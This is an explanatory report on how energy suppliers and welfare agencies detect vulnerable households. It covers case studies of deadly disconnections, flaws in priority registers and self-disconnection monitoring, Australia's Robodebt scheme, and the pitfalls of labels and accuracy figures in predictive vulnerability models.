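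A medical certificate is useful to an automated system because it is a dated document that lets the utility's program suspend disconnection without judging anyone's health. But a household without a certificate may still include someone who is ill. People who depend on powered equipment are the most obvious candidates for medical protection, yet they are more likely than others to receive a disconnection notice.

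### Four households with a shutoff notice

The surveys show who is at risk but not what people do in the days before the shutoff deadline. *From Notice To Action*, a 2026 conference paper by Korb and Lee-Babineaux, followed four American households that had just received shutoff notices. For five days in late 2024, the participants filmed their homes and recorded their phone screens as they tried to pay bills or apply for help. Each participant also gave interviews at the start and end.

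The first obstacle was recognizing the disconnection notice. One Ohio household owed $12,873, a debt that came with a house it had inherited. It mistook its final notice for junk mail because the notice came in the same kind of plain white envelope as the utility's advertisements for LED lights. Forty-nine states require a written notice by mail, but only 21 also require a phone call.

The same household could not prove its income because one partner's job did not provide formal payslips, so the state and the utility both refused to help. By comparison, supermarket and online discount schemes accepted another participant who provided a photograph of a government benefits card.

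That participant, also in Ohio, suddenly owed $472 when an old assistance plan expired and the debt it had suspended returned to the bill. The explanation was not on the bill, so they had to phone. To reapply for state help, they had to call at exactly 7 a.m. to try for one of a limited number of appointments. They gave up on the online form because it did not work properly on a smartphone. A New York household of four with an income of $11,000 a year missed an assistance event because they had no transport.

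Two participants assumed the company would not disconnect them while they were talking to it about payment. This belief is dangerous in any state where a phone call does not stop the disconnection process.

The fourth participant, in Michigan, was having chemotherapy and was one day from disconnection over $274. They had a household income of $111,000 and avoided disconnection by paying the bill rather than by claiming medical protection. The other three could not afford to pay, and relied on a person at the utility or a local agency to find a solution.

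Four cases can show that a barrier exists and how it works, but not how common it is. The study also cannot provide a complete list of barriers, because one that affects one household in ten would be missing from about two-thirds of random samples of four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). These four were not chosen at random. The researchers paid them $280 each, recruited them through an online platform and interviewed them by video first, which would tend to exclude people without internet access and people too ill or overwhelmed to take part, so the study may understate the difficulties.

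Taking part also changed how the participants acted. One said the daily diary prompted them to restart an application they had been avoiding, and another made an appointment with a local agency after charting the household budget. All four had some arrangement in place by the end, but they might not have managed it without a researcher's interest.

### Folole Muliaga

On 29 May 2007, a contractor for the New Zealand company Mercury Energy cut off the power to Folole Muliaga's home in Auckland over a debt of NZ$168.40. She was 45 and used an oxygen machine. *Corporate social responsibility* (Bridgman, 2009) describes what happened, drawing on the coroner's findings. Mrs Muliaga asked the contractor to give the family a chance. He could see tubes coming from her nose, but he did not know what they were for and did not think it was his business to ask. After he left, she struggled to breathe.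 Her son could not call an ambulance from the house because the phone was also cut off, and she died before help called from a neighbour's phone could save her.

RNZ's *Cutting off power contributed to Muliaga death* (2008) reports the coroner's finding that the loss of oxygen therapy and the stress of the disconnection both contributed to Muliaga's death. Mercury at first said it did not know anyone in the home was at risk, but her husband had phoned the company on 1 May and mentioned four times that she was in hospital. A former Mercury manager told the inquest that this was not enough to show she needed electricity for her health, the NZ Herald reported. Her husband did not name her illness, and the call handler did not ask about it.

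A ban on disconnecting anyone who depends on powered medical equipment might have failed to protect Mrs Muliaga, even though she fit that description. The hospital gave her the oxygen machines when it discharged her on 11 May, ten days after the phone call. If the call handler had asked whether anyone at home relied on such equipment, the truthful answer would probably have been no.

After her death, Mercury began asking callers about medical dependence before starting the disconnection process. It also began visiting customers it could not reach by phone, NZ Herald reported. The disconnection process took six to seven weeks in her case, so a question at the start would also have come too early. To protect her, Mercury would have had to ask again just before cutting the power, or tell contractors to stop whenever they saw medical equipment.

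The written standards at the time were only guidelines. In 2005, when the Electricity Commission proposed guidelines for low-income customers, Mercury's parent company had argued that nobody had shown a problem with existing practice. It also warned that delaying disconnection would signal to vulnerable people that they could pay their electricity bill last. Mercury admitted at the inquest that it had not followed all the guidelines. New Zealand later rewrote them, then replaced them in 2021. When the 2021 version was still voluntary, the Public Health Communication Centre reported that almost a quarter of medically dependent consumers were not protected.

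### Stephanie Pullman

Stephanie Pullman, aged 72, died in September 2018 after Arizona Public Service cut off her electricity on a day when the temperature reached 107°F (42°C). The Associated Press (2019) reported that she had paid $125 of a $176 bill. Phoenix New Times' *APS Suspends Shutoffs After New Times Asks About Customer Death* describes account records showing that she had been falling behind since May but kept making payments. After a notice for $122.24 in July, she paid $110.88.

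Arizona already had some medical protection against disconnection, according to Blog for Arizona's *AZ Corporation Commission adopts moratorium on electric utility disconnections*, but Pullman, who had heart disease, still lost power. Staff at the state regulator did not dispute that the utility had followed the rules, but the utility could not document every step. The Associated Press reported that the rules required a "personal visit" before disconnection, and that the staff could not tell whether leaving a notice on her door handle counted. A database could easily have recorded the notice as a completed visit.

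The regulator acted within a week of the first news reports. Its emergency rule banned disconnections from 1 June to 15 October, and it made permanent rules in 2022. Utilities can now either stop disconnections between those dates or stop them on days forecast to be above 95°F or below 32°F, according to Observer-Reporter's *An Arizona woman died after her power was cut over a debt*. Either option would have prevented the September disconnection.

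### Which criterion would have worked?

The table applies several written criteria to both women.

| Criterion | Folole Muliaga | Stephanie Pullman | What the company must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered medical equipment | Covered | None reported | What is in the home now |
| Certified serious illness | Covered, with a certificate | Probably covered, with a certificate | A clinician's opinion |
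| Aged 75 or over | Not covered | Not covered | Date of birth |
| Forecast above 95°F | Not covered | Covered | The forecast |
| 1 June to 15 October | Not covered | Covered | The date |
| Debt below US$300 | Covered | Covered | The balance |

Pullman was three years below the age limit Ofgem later set for its do-not-install list. Mrs Muliaga died three days before the New Zealand winter began, so even a local version of the date rule might not have covered her.

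A minimum debt for disconnection is the only criterion in the table that would have protected both women without a certificate. Arizona had a $300 minimum by 2023. Ofgem's £200 debt trigger would also have ruled out involuntary installation of a prepayment meter in either case, although Ofgem did not design it to identify vulnerable people. The company already knows how much the customer owes, and the customer does not have to explain an illness to anyone.

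But a minimum debt for disconnection protects people only while they owe less than that amount. Colorado's minimum is just $50, but Carley and colleagues point out that a high minimum lets customers build up debts that are harder to repay. The Ohio household that owed $12,873 would have passed any of these limits years earlier. Protection for such a household still depends on the date, the weather forecast or whether someone finds out who lives there.

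## How do the usual signs of vulnerability fail?

An energy company usually has to rely on indirect signs of who lives in a home, such as a code on a register, a missed payment or a meter that has run out of credit. A sign may never reach the company, or it may arrive and not change what happens next.

### From a conversation to a code

The Priority Services Register protects a household only if four steps work. The supplier has to ask about the household's circumstances, the customer has to answer fully, an employee has to record the right code, and the person or software deciding about the meter has to use it. If the first two steps each worked 80% of the time and the last two each worked 95% of the time, the register would protect about 58% of vulnerable households (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95). Perfecting the last two steps would raise this only to 64%, because most of the losses come from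 customers whom nobody asked or who did not answer fully.

These percentages are invented, but the later steps fail in practice. In its market review, Ofgem found that some vulnerabilities were unrecorded and that some codes for medical dependence did not automatically stop an installation. A supplier that already holds such a code should not need to rely on later checks, because one condition in its software could remove every customer with that code from the process.

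Some OVO customers lost protection even after the first three steps had worked. Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into OVO Energy Limited prepayment meter practices* (2026) covers July 2018 to June 2024 and concerns customers who were already on prepayment. Ofgem sampled only people whom OVO had recorded as dependent on their supply, yet it found a significant number of cases in which OVO had failed in its duty to monitor whether prepayment was suitable. Some customers ran out of credit and heard nothing from OVO.

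OVO had many well-worded procedures, but its staff did not reliably follow them, and some of its training documents contradicted each other. Ofgem also found that the company had failed to keep some customers' register entries up to date.

Ofgem did not publish the failure rate in its sample. It chose the sample from customers already on the register, so the sample also cannot show how many vulnerable customers OVO had never recorded. The sampled customers had a better chance of protection than people whose needs OVO did not know about.

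### Does "knowingly" reward not knowing?

The industry's promise on disconnection depends on the same records. Energy UK (2019) described an earlier version, the Safety Net, as a voluntary code signed by the six largest suppliers. In the current version, Energy UK's *Appendix 1 Principles Commitments 2024* (2024), suppliers promise to "never knowingly disconnect a vulnerable customer at any time of year". The promise covers homes with a child under six, or under 16 during a winter moratorium. It also covers customers who cannot safeguard their own welfare, or that of others in the home, because of age, health, disability or severe financial insecurity.

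There is a fair argument for the word "knowingly". No supplier can guarantee that it will never misjudge a household it cannot see, and few would sign a promise they were certain to break. But the word also means that a supplier that never asks about vulnerability will rarely break the promise.

Suppose two suppliers each plan to disconnect 1,000 households, 200 of them vulnerable. One asks careful questions and identifies 150 of the 200, while the other asks almost nothing and identifies 20. Each supplier then mistakenly disconnects one in ten of the vulnerable households it has identified.

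| Vulnerable households | Supplier that asks | Supplier that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | 150 | 20 |
| Disconnected despite a record | 15 | 2 |
| Disconnected with no record | 50 | 180 |
| Disconnected in total | 65 | 182 |

If a disconnection counts as a breach only when the household has a record, the careful supplier has 15 breaches and the careless one has two, even though the careless supplier disconnects almost three times as many vulnerable households.

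Other rules reduce the advantage of not asking. A supplier's licence requires it to look for vulnerable customers, and Ofgem found that British Gas had broken that requirement. According to CPAG, a child poverty charity, suppliers were also supposed to prioritise reconnecting a customer under the Safety Net if they discovered a vulnerability after disconnection, with 24 hours considered a reasonable time, or less for a smart meter. That helps only if the supplier finds out, and a day without power may be too long for someone whose breathing equipment needs electricity.

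The findings against OVO and British Gas describe poor processes. They do not show that either company avoided learning about its customers in order to keep the promise, but the incentive to do so exists. Extending the promise to cover what a supplier *should have known* would remove much of that incentive. An auditor would then need to see when the supplier last asked, and the supplier's software would need to store "asked, and the customer said no" separately from "never asked".

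The promise is also limited to disconnection by the supplier, so it does not apply when a vulnerable customer's prepayment credit runs out.

### People who pay by going cold

A household may keep up its energy payments by leaving the heating off, so a clean payment record doesn't show that the household is coping.

Debt can fail to identify vulnerable older customers. In the survey that Ofgem used for its 2023 decision, 2% of older customers were in debt to their supplier, compared with 7% of credit customers overall. A program that treated debt as its main sign of hardship would rank older people among the customers least at risk, although a cold home is more dangerous for them than for most people.

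Such a program might miss many people who cannot afford their energy. In the same survey, about seven in ten respondents on the Priority Services Register said they could not afford theirs. Ofgem estimated that only 8% to 12% of households with a disability or health condition were in debt to their supplier. If the two percentages applied to the same people, more than four-fifths of those who could not afford their energy would have had no such debt. But the two groups only partly overlap, and people may mean different things by "can't afford". Ofgem acknowledges that customers can struggle to pay a bill or top up a meter without creating bad debt.

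Prepayment makes the payment record even less informative. A household that cannot top up stops buying energy, so its debt may grow much more slowly than on a credit meter, and its account may look healthier. National Energy Action (2026) warns that for households whose income does not cover their essential costs, prepayment turns unaffordable debt into self-disconnection and under-heating.

Low energy use can be a sign of vulnerability, but it is an unreliable one. Fawcett, Palmer and colleagues analysed four years of smart meter data from 11,500 British prepayment customers, a group in which fuel poverty is common, and found that they used less energy than the general population. But a supplier that flagged every low user would wrongly flag people who live in small, well-insulated flats or are often away. It would also miss a family that used an average amount of energy in a draughty house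 and was still cold.

### Scoring the building

The Warm Home Discount is a government scheme that takes money off energy bills in winter. To qualify, most households on means-tested benefits in England and Wales also had to live in a home that the government estimated was costly to heat, based on the building's type, age and floor area. The government dropped this test for the winter of 2025–26.

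The formula used existing records, so nobody had to describe an illness or fill in a form about the heating. But it estimated the cost of heating a building, which is only part of what makes a cold home dangerous. Two identical flats got the same score even if one had a broken boiler. Someone with lung disease who was at home all day in a small modern flat could score lower than a healthy person who was rarely at home in a large Victorian house.

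Dropping the test removed those errors, but the scheme still uses benefits as a proxy for need, so it misses people who have not claimed a benefit they are entitled to and people whose income is just above the limit.

Customers can also meet all the conditions and still not be paid on time. An error in OVO's systems left 11,646 customers without payments due by 31 March 2024, according to AllMind's *Am I eligible for Ovo Energy's £400 compensation?*, and they were not paid until November 2025. About two-thirds of them (7,726) were on the Priority Services Register, and 4,066 were medically vulnerable. Ofgem required OVO to pay an extra £100 to anyone who had self-disconnected in the two months after the deadline, so some customers may have lost their supply because of the error.

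### Whom the monitoring leaves out

A supplier can see directly from a smart prepayment meter that a home has lost its supply. This is much better evidence than a guess based on age or payment history, and British suppliers have a duty to look for it. The British Gas investigation, best known for its audit of forced installations, also examined how the company carried out that duty.

Ofgem found that British Gas excluded from its monitoring customers who had opted out and some who had recently been in contact. The second exclusion makes sense only if the contact solved the customer's problem. A customer who phoned on Monday to say they could not afford to top up might be excluded because of that call, and then lose their supply on Wednesday.

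British Gas also limited itself to four interventions a year for each customer. Across all suppliers, gas meters that ran out of credit in the last quarter of 2022 did so an average of 5.3 times. If British Gas had responded every time, a customer with that average would have reached the annual limit in less than three months. The limit was hardest on people who needed the most help. Citizens Advice's *Kept in the dark* estimated that more than 130,000 households with a disabled or chronically ill member were losing supply at least once a week because they could not afford to top up. Four interventions would cover at most one in 13 of such a household's interruptions over a year.

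British Gas used the same approach for traditional and smart prepayment meters, even though smart meters provide more detailed data. Traditional meters provide no comparable signal, and according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero*, Ofgem cannot collect self-disconnection data for them. A supplier can see that a customer has stopped topping up, but that customer may have moved out, gone on holiday or run out of money.

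Some smart meters have the same problem. Ofgem's *State of the Market Energy Retail Highlights January 2026* (2026) reports that about 8.3% of all smart meters were not operating in smart mode, although suppliers had restored more than 900,000 since July 2024. The share among prepayment customers could be higher or lower. If a prepayment meter loses its connection, the supplier may not see that the credit has run out, and the customer may have to travel to a shop to top up. Ofgem's market review warns that this can make prepayment unsuitable for someone with limited mobility.

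A supplier can notice a sign of vulnerability and still respond too late. During its investigation, OVO introduced welfare visits for vulnerable customers who had been without supply for more than 72 hours and had not answered its messages. The care worker with recurrent depression in the earlier example would have been without heating for eight days, and a prompt visit on the fourth day could halve that. But in the last quarter of 2022, about 76% of gas self-disconnections across the industry lasted three days or less. A 72-hour rule would not lead to a visit in any of those cases, even if a home lost its supply for two days every week.

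Someone may choose prepayment to avoid a large bill and still be unable to afford enough credit in January. Their choice can therefore be mistaken for proof that prepayment suits them. Citizens Advice points out that the rules are ambiguous about vulnerable people who ask for prepayment and then struggle to stay on supply.

### Disconnection fell, but did the harm move?

Lawrence Slade, then chief executive of Energy UK, wrote that the number of disconnections by British suppliers had fallen dramatically since the Safety Net began in 2004. An Ofgem director told MoneySavingExpert that by 2018 suppliers had almost stopped disconnecting people. Anyone looking only at disconnections would conclude that hardly anyone was losing their supply because of money.

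The smart meter data in Ofgem's 2023 decision give a different impression.

| Quarter | Gas self-disconnections | Gas meters affected | Electricity self-disconnections | Electricity meters affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2021 | 1.56 million | 387,000 | 1.60 million | 506,000 |
| Jan–Mar 2022 | 1.69 million | 401,000 | 1.57 million | 509,000 |
| Apr–Jun 2022 | 1.47 million | 382,000 | 2.32 million | 657,000 |
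| Jul–Sep 2022 | 1.58 million | 294,000 | 2.38 million | 646,000 |
| Oct–Dec 2022 | 3.15 million | 590,000 | 1.26 million | 430,000 |

There were 3.15 million gas self-disconnections in the last quarter, about twice the number in any of the four earlier quarters, so that figure is not typical. Electricity self-disconnections almost halved at the same time, and the total for both fuels rose by only 11%. The government was paying support into electricity accounts that winter, which may explain part of the difference.

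The number of gas interruptions lasting more than an hour also rose, from about 1.2 million to 2.9 million in a single quarter. Cold weather and high prices could have caused this, but such a sudden rise might also mean that some suppliers had changed how they recorded interruptions.

Many people suspect that when suppliers replaced disconnection with prepayment, the harm moved from supplier disconnection to self-disconnection. This is an inference. Ofgem's published series for supplier disconnections begins in 2006, but its series for smart meter self-disconnections begins only in spring 2022. Most of the fall in supplier disconnections happened before then, so nobody can check whether self-disconnections rose over the same years.

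The two counts also measure different events. A household that a supplier disconnects usually has to arrange reconnection, while one that self-disconnects can restore its own supply within minutes if it has the money. The 3.15 million interruptions cannot all be replacements for disconnections. Some people forget to top up, and many prepayment customers chose the meter or moved into a home that already had one, and their supplier would never have disconnected them.

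Self-disconnection very likely replaces some disconnections by suppliers, because suppliers must try prepayment before disconnecting a household, and prepayment often leads to interruptions. Fawcett and colleagues found that 63% of the households in their sample self-disconnected at least once a year. If a supplier moved 100 households to prepayment instead of disconnecting them, and they behaved like that sample, 63 would still lose supply at least once that year. Their interruptions would probably be shorter, which is a real improvement, but the supplier would report zero disconnections, as if the problem had gone. To measure the shift, a researcher would need to follow households threatened with disconnection and record how long each was without supply under either arrangement.

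Averages can also hide serious harm. Households in the same study lost supply for an average of 28 hours a year. If 99 households lost 15 hours each and one lost 1,315 hours, the average would still be 28, even though that one household would have had no supply for nearly eight weeks.

Surveys can reach homes with traditional meters, which smart meter data leave out. Citizens Advice's *Millions left in the cold and dark* estimated that 3.2 million people in Great Britain ran out of credit in 2022 because they could not afford to top up. The estimate came from a poll of 4,384 UK adults and depends on their memories, but it separates people who could not afford to top up from people who forgot to, which a meter reading cannot do.

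### Defaults for people who do not answer

The weekly debt deduction may be a default rate that the supplier chose before it knew anything about the household. Ofgem's market review found that some suppliers had set default rates too high for customers to afford. They applied these rates when a customer was out during a forced installation, or when they could not reach the customer before a remote switch. Customers could agree a lower rate if they got in touch afterwards, but those who did not, perhaps because they were ill or had no phone credit, stayed on the high one.

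Suppose a household needs £25 of energy a week and can top up by £30. A debt deduction of £5 leaves exactly enough. A default deduction of £12 leaves £18, so the household would be without supply for about two days each week. Its income and health are the same in both cases, so the harm depends on whether someone made a phone call. If the supplier used the lowest rate until it had spoken to the household, it would recover the debt more slowly but would avoid this risk.

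Defaults also affected the extra credit that suppliers lend to vulnerable prepayment customers who have lost their supply or are about to. British Gas's licence required it to consider each vulnerable customer's circumstances, but the company set standard limits on how much of this credit customers could have and how often. Its call handlers enforced these limits. They could refer a case to someone else, but the guidance on when to do so was unclear.

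In 2023 British Gas replaced that referral process with Open Banking, which lets a company see a customer's bank data with their permission. Customers who already owed money for extra credit had to share their data to get more, and the company normally turned down anyone who refused. Ofgem found that this also broke the rules.

Bank data can help a supplier set a repayment rate by showing how much money someone has left after paying for essentials. But refusing to share it is weak evidence that someone does not need help. A customer might refuse because they distrust the company, have no online banking or share an account with a controlling partner, none of which makes it safer for them to be without heating.

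Suppliers have a reason to limit this credit, because customers have to repay it. Ofgem's *Regulatory expectations on suppliers’ use of Additional Support Credit* (2025) notes that the monthly total rose from about £4 million before September 2022 to between £8 million and £18 million. Ofgem wants suppliers to treat the credit as temporary help and to look for longer-term solutions when a customer needs it repeatedly. Suppliers may refuse it if they think a customer is misusing it, for example by giving false information or breaking the repayment terms and then not engaging with the supplier.

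The care worker would match the last description whenever she was ill. She would miss her repayments and stop answering the phone, just like someone who never meant to repay. Ofgem tells suppliers to investigate suspected misuse thoroughly, decide each case individually and record their reasons. Following those instructions would protect her, but a program that refused credit after two missed repayments and an unanswered message would break them.

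Utilita's *Changes to our Additional Support Credit (ASC) process* told customers they would have to meet a new condition to get the credit, citing Ofgem's guidance as the reason. Conditions can help a supplier direct support to the right people, but each one gives customers in difficulty another thing to prove. According to Citizens Advice, suppliers worry that a small minority of people who can afford to pay are misusing the prepayment rules. Tougher checks would catch some of them, but would probably also turn away people who need the credit and cannot complete the checks.

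### Robodebt and the flags that lapsed

In Australia, an automated system used by the Department of Human Services treated a person's failure to reply as grounds for a debt. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began with pilots in 2015 and ran for about four years. It was meant to recover overpaid benefits by comparing the earnings people had reported to the department with those their employers had reported to the tax office.

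Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but employers often reported one total for a longer period. If someone did not explain a difference between the two records, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in that period and calculated a debt as though the person had earned the average in each one.

Suppose someone claimed benefits while out of work for 13 fortnights, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Their employer reported A$26,000 for the year. The system would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which the person had earned nothing. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the system would claim an overpayment of A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights. The false debt would be A$5,850, or A$6,435 with a 10% penalty.

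Before Robodebt, staff used the same kind of mismatch to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review. They checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt moved the burden of proof to the recipient and aimed to review about 867,000 possible overpayments from three financial years. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. Some letters went to old addresses, and some people could not get payslips from several years earlier.

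The department had evidence that many people would not reply. Only about 40% of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots, according to the official inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). At that rate, the department would have received no reply in about 520,000 of the 867,000 cases.

Vulnerability flags were supposed to keep some recipients out of the Robodebt scheme or get them more help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the department applied the flags inconsistently and that they often "lapsed" from a person's file. The system could then treat the person like anyone else, even if their illness or disability had not changed.

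In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government services minister, Bill Shorten, told parliament that people in full-time residential care, people with intellectual or physical impairments, people fleeing domestic violence and homeless people had received no extra support when the Robodebt scheme began. Shorten was attacking the previous government, which had created the scheme, so his account is not neutral.

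The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, made several recommendations about vulnerability flags:

- The benefits agency should document whom it means to exclude from a debt process, and normally put the exclusion into the technical specification for the software.
- It should record anything that affects a person's ability to respond, even if their benefit does not require them to do things such as look for work.
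- It should contact a person before removing a flag, and no flag should expire automatically.
- It should work out which vulnerable groups a new process will affect, and consult organisations that represent them.

The first recommendation would also address the failure of some British suppliers to exclude customers with a code for medical dependence. A policy that exempts vulnerable people has no effect on a program until someone writes the exemption into it. The reason for the second recommendation is that a flag created for one purpose may not suit another. For example, a person might manage their ordinary benefit claim well but be unable to reconstruct their earnings from five years ago while in hospital.

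The Australian government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle. Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* reports that the welfare organisation ACOSS was still asking for clearer protections for people in vulnerable circumstances.

A ban on automatic expiry would cost energy suppliers money. Old flags lead to false alarms, such as the family whose child was a baby when they joined the register and is now twelve. A program can safely work out from a date of birth that a child is no longer under five, but it cannot work out from a date that someone has recovered from depression. For such conditions, a supplier could use the date as a reminder to contact the customer and keep the flag until someone confirms that it no longer applies. The supplier would collect less money from some households that had recovered and never replied, but it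 would not treat a missed phone call as proof that a customer was well.

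## Can a model predict who is vulnerable?

Any single sign of vulnerability can mislead a supplier, but a learned model can combine dozens of signs, give each a different weight, and might find households that no fixed rule would catch. To train one, a supplier needs past cases, each with a label recording whether the household was vulnerable. The model learns patterns in the other data that match the labels, so it also learns any mistakes in them.

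### Four possible labels

No supplier's database records which customers are truly vulnerable, partly because vulnerability changes over time and with what the supplier does. A model would have to predict an outcome the supplier can observe instead.

| Label | What a model would learn to predict | People the label misses |
|---|---|---|
| On the Priority Services Register | Who has heard of the register and joined it | Eligible people who never joined |
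| Paid late | Who pays late, for whatever reason | People who pay on time by going cold |
| Self-disconnected | Whose prepayment credit runs out | Anyone on a credit meter, and people who ration their energy |
| Later harm to health | Whose illness a doctor or hospital records | People who fall ill and get no treatment |

Register membership is the easiest label to use because suppliers already hold it. But Utility Week's sponsored article *Putting vulnerability in the spotlight* reports that more than 80% of UK adults have not heard of the register. It also cites a study in which 21% of eligible people who knew about the register had not joined. Over half of them gave embarrassment as a reason, and 35% gave pride. The training data would label a widower with heart failure who was too proud to join as not needing help, and the model would then give lower scores to people like him.

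Self-disconnection is closer to the harm itself. In August 2026, Mansilla, Gallage and Sanchez-Campos, in *Operationalising the Lived Experience of Energy Vulnerability*, proposed a label built from smart meter data. They classify a household as acutely vulnerable if at least two of these statements are true:

- it uses much less energy than its building and the weather would predict
- it uses unusually little energy in a home with a poor efficiency rating
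- its gas supply is zero in freezing weather.

This label doesn't require anyone to join a register or describe an illness. But an empty, draughty house in January would meet all three conditions. The first two also overlap, since a family that uses very little energy in a badly insulated home will often meet both. Requiring two signals is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. The researchers have so far presented a design but no accuracy results.

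Harm to health is closest to what the rules are meant to prevent. However, suppliers do not hold medical records, and those records measure the treatment people received, which may be less than they needed. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem in an American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a label for their health needs. The algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients, as Coston (2026) recounts in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. People who get less care than they need also cost less, so the label made them look healthier than they were.

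Researchers have since used the case as a warning about labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes five ways a stand-in label can bias a model. One arises when the decision itself changes the label. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise costs while improving the patient's health. Similarly, extra energy credit may keep someone warm in January but leave them owing more in February, so a model with debt as its label would count the help as a bad result.

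### 94.6% accuracy from gas readings

*Can we identify vulnerable energy customers from smart meter data?* (Ushakova, Mikhaylov and Simpson, 2024) describes a pilot with British Gas that tested whether a household's gas use reveals that it is vulnerable. The pilot used half-hourly readings from 2,000 Scottish meters in 2014. About 25% of the households had a vulnerability flag. A neural network classified 76% of households correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 75% of the time.

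A later version appeared to do much better. *Predicting Energy Customer Vulnerability Using Smart Meter Data* (Ushakova and Jankin Mikhaylov, 2018) reported 94.6% accuracy with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Ushakova's doctoral thesis, *Generating Insights from Smart Meter Data* (2019), gives the details. The sample had 1,919 meters in northern England and parts of Scotland, and 24% of the households had a flag. The model predicted the flag from each day's 48 half-hourly gas readings.

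The flag recorded whether the supplier had applied at least one of several measures to the household. These included priority services, a grant and the Warm Home Discount, but being a credit customer in debt also counted. The flag therefore combined register membership, low income and failure to pay. A model could match it fairly well by identifying people who owed money, even if its predictions reflected nothing about illness or cold.

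The thesis also reports recall and precision figures that are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 94.6%. The random forest had a recall of 0.81 (it found 81% of the households with the label) and a precision of 0.79 (79% of the households it picked out had the label). Among 1,000 households, 240 would have the label, and the model would find about 194 of them, miss 46 and wrongly pick out another 52. Those 98 errors give an accuracy of about 90%. If Ushakova calculated the figures on a sample rebalanced so that half the households had the label, the same recall and precision would give an accuracy of about 80%.

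Another row in the results lists a recall of 0.81, a precision of 0.99 and an accuracy of 76.2% for a support vector machine, a different kind of model. These figures cannot all be correct for the same test, because with that recall and precision, accuracy would be at least 80% whatever the mix of households. The columns may describe different samples, or some of the numbers may be wrong.

The testing method could also have inflated the accuracy. Ushakova tested the models by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. If some of a home's February days were in the training data and others were in the test data, the model could have done well by recognising the home. It would then be much less accurate for homes that were not in the training data.

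The data gave little support to Ushakova's expectation that vulnerable customers would use less gas as winter approached. Their use was spread more evenly through the day, which suggests that they were at home. People who are at home all day include many who are ill or out of work, but also healthy pensioners and people who work from home. The thesis calls the analysis "a demonstration, rather than complete solution".

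### Predicting who pays late

*Propensity-to-Pay* (Bashar, Astin-Walmsley and colleagues, 2020) is a much larger study that used late payment as its label. The researchers worked with a Queensland energy company on 5.05 million household bills. They used 34 pieces of information to predict, on the day the company issued each bill, whether the customer would pay it by the due date. Eight of these came from the census and described the customer's neighbourhood. The researchers trained seven models on the older 80% of the bills and tested them on the newest 20%, which is realistic because a company would use such a model to predict whether future bills will be paid on time.

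The most accurate model classified 68.4% of the test bills correctly, compared with 58.5% for assuming that every customer would pay on time. Another model found 74% of the late bills but also wrongly flagged 41% of the bills that customers paid on time. The researchers had chosen the sample to contain nearly as many late bills as on-time ones, so a company using the model on ordinary bills would probably see a larger share of false alarms.

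Bashar and colleagues present their models as a way to find customers who are going into hardship, but the models learned only to predict whether people paid by the due date. This measure counts a surgeon who can afford the bill but forgets to open it as a case of hardship, and misses a pensioner who turns off the heating to pay on time. The most important features included the customer's age range, the month of the bill and the median income of the area, so two neighbours of the same age could get similar scores even if only one had lost a job.

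The researchers tried to make the predictions safer by using a model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It makes each prediction 100 times with slightly different settings. If the results vary widely, the model can decline to classify the bill and leave the decision to someone else. This could prevent some careless decisions, but it only measures uncertainty about payment. The model could correctly and confidently predict that the pensioner will pay without identifying them as vulnerable.

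### Accuracy when few households are vulnerable

Even with a perfect label, an accuracy figure can be misleading when vulnerability is rare. Suppose a supplier has 100,000 indebted accounts, of which 5,000 are vulnerable. An invented model catches 90% of the vulnerable households and correctly clears 94.6% of the rest. (The gas study reported the same percentage for all households together, which is a different measure.)

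| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Not vulnerable | 5,130 | 89,870 | 95,000 |
| Total | 9,630 | 90,370 | 100,000 |

The model misses 500 of the 5,000 vulnerable households and wrongly flags 5,130 others, so only 47% of its flags are correct. Its overall accuracy is 94.4%. A model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate but miss all 5,000 vulnerable households, so accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between them.

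The invented model is still useful for deciding whom to visit. Welfare officers would find about 480 vulnerable households if they visited 9,630 accounts at random, and 4,500 if they visited the 9,630 flagged accounts. But the absence of a flag is a poor reason to force a meter on anyone, since about one in 181 unflagged households is vulnerable. A model has the least data on people who never phone or write, so many of the 500 vulnerable households it misses would probably resemble the couple who left their letters unopened.

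The share of correct flags also depends on how broadly the supplier defines vulnerability. The next table changes the number of vulnerable accounts but keeps the same catch rate and clearance rate.

| Vulnerable accounts in 100,000 | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 5,130 | 47% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 4,320 | 81% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,700 | 94% |

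The bottom row is plausible, since about half of UK adults have at least one of the FCA's characteristics of vulnerability. With a definition that broad, nearly every flag would be right, but the model would miss ten times as many people as in the top row. A vendor could truthfully advertise that either 47% or 94% of the same software's flags are right, so a supplier needs to know what share of people in the test data were vulnerable before it compares products.

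### Tools already in use

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of Britain's benefits system, already scans letters and other documents for signs of vulnerability. Its official record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published in November 2025, describes software that processes about 25,000 of them a day, some handwritten, and checks for eight kinds of vulnerability, including financial hardship, domestic abuse and risk of suicide. Staff get a daily list of the letters it flags and decide whether to act. The scanner is not used to make decisions about benefits, and the department kept its existing procedures for spotting people at risk.

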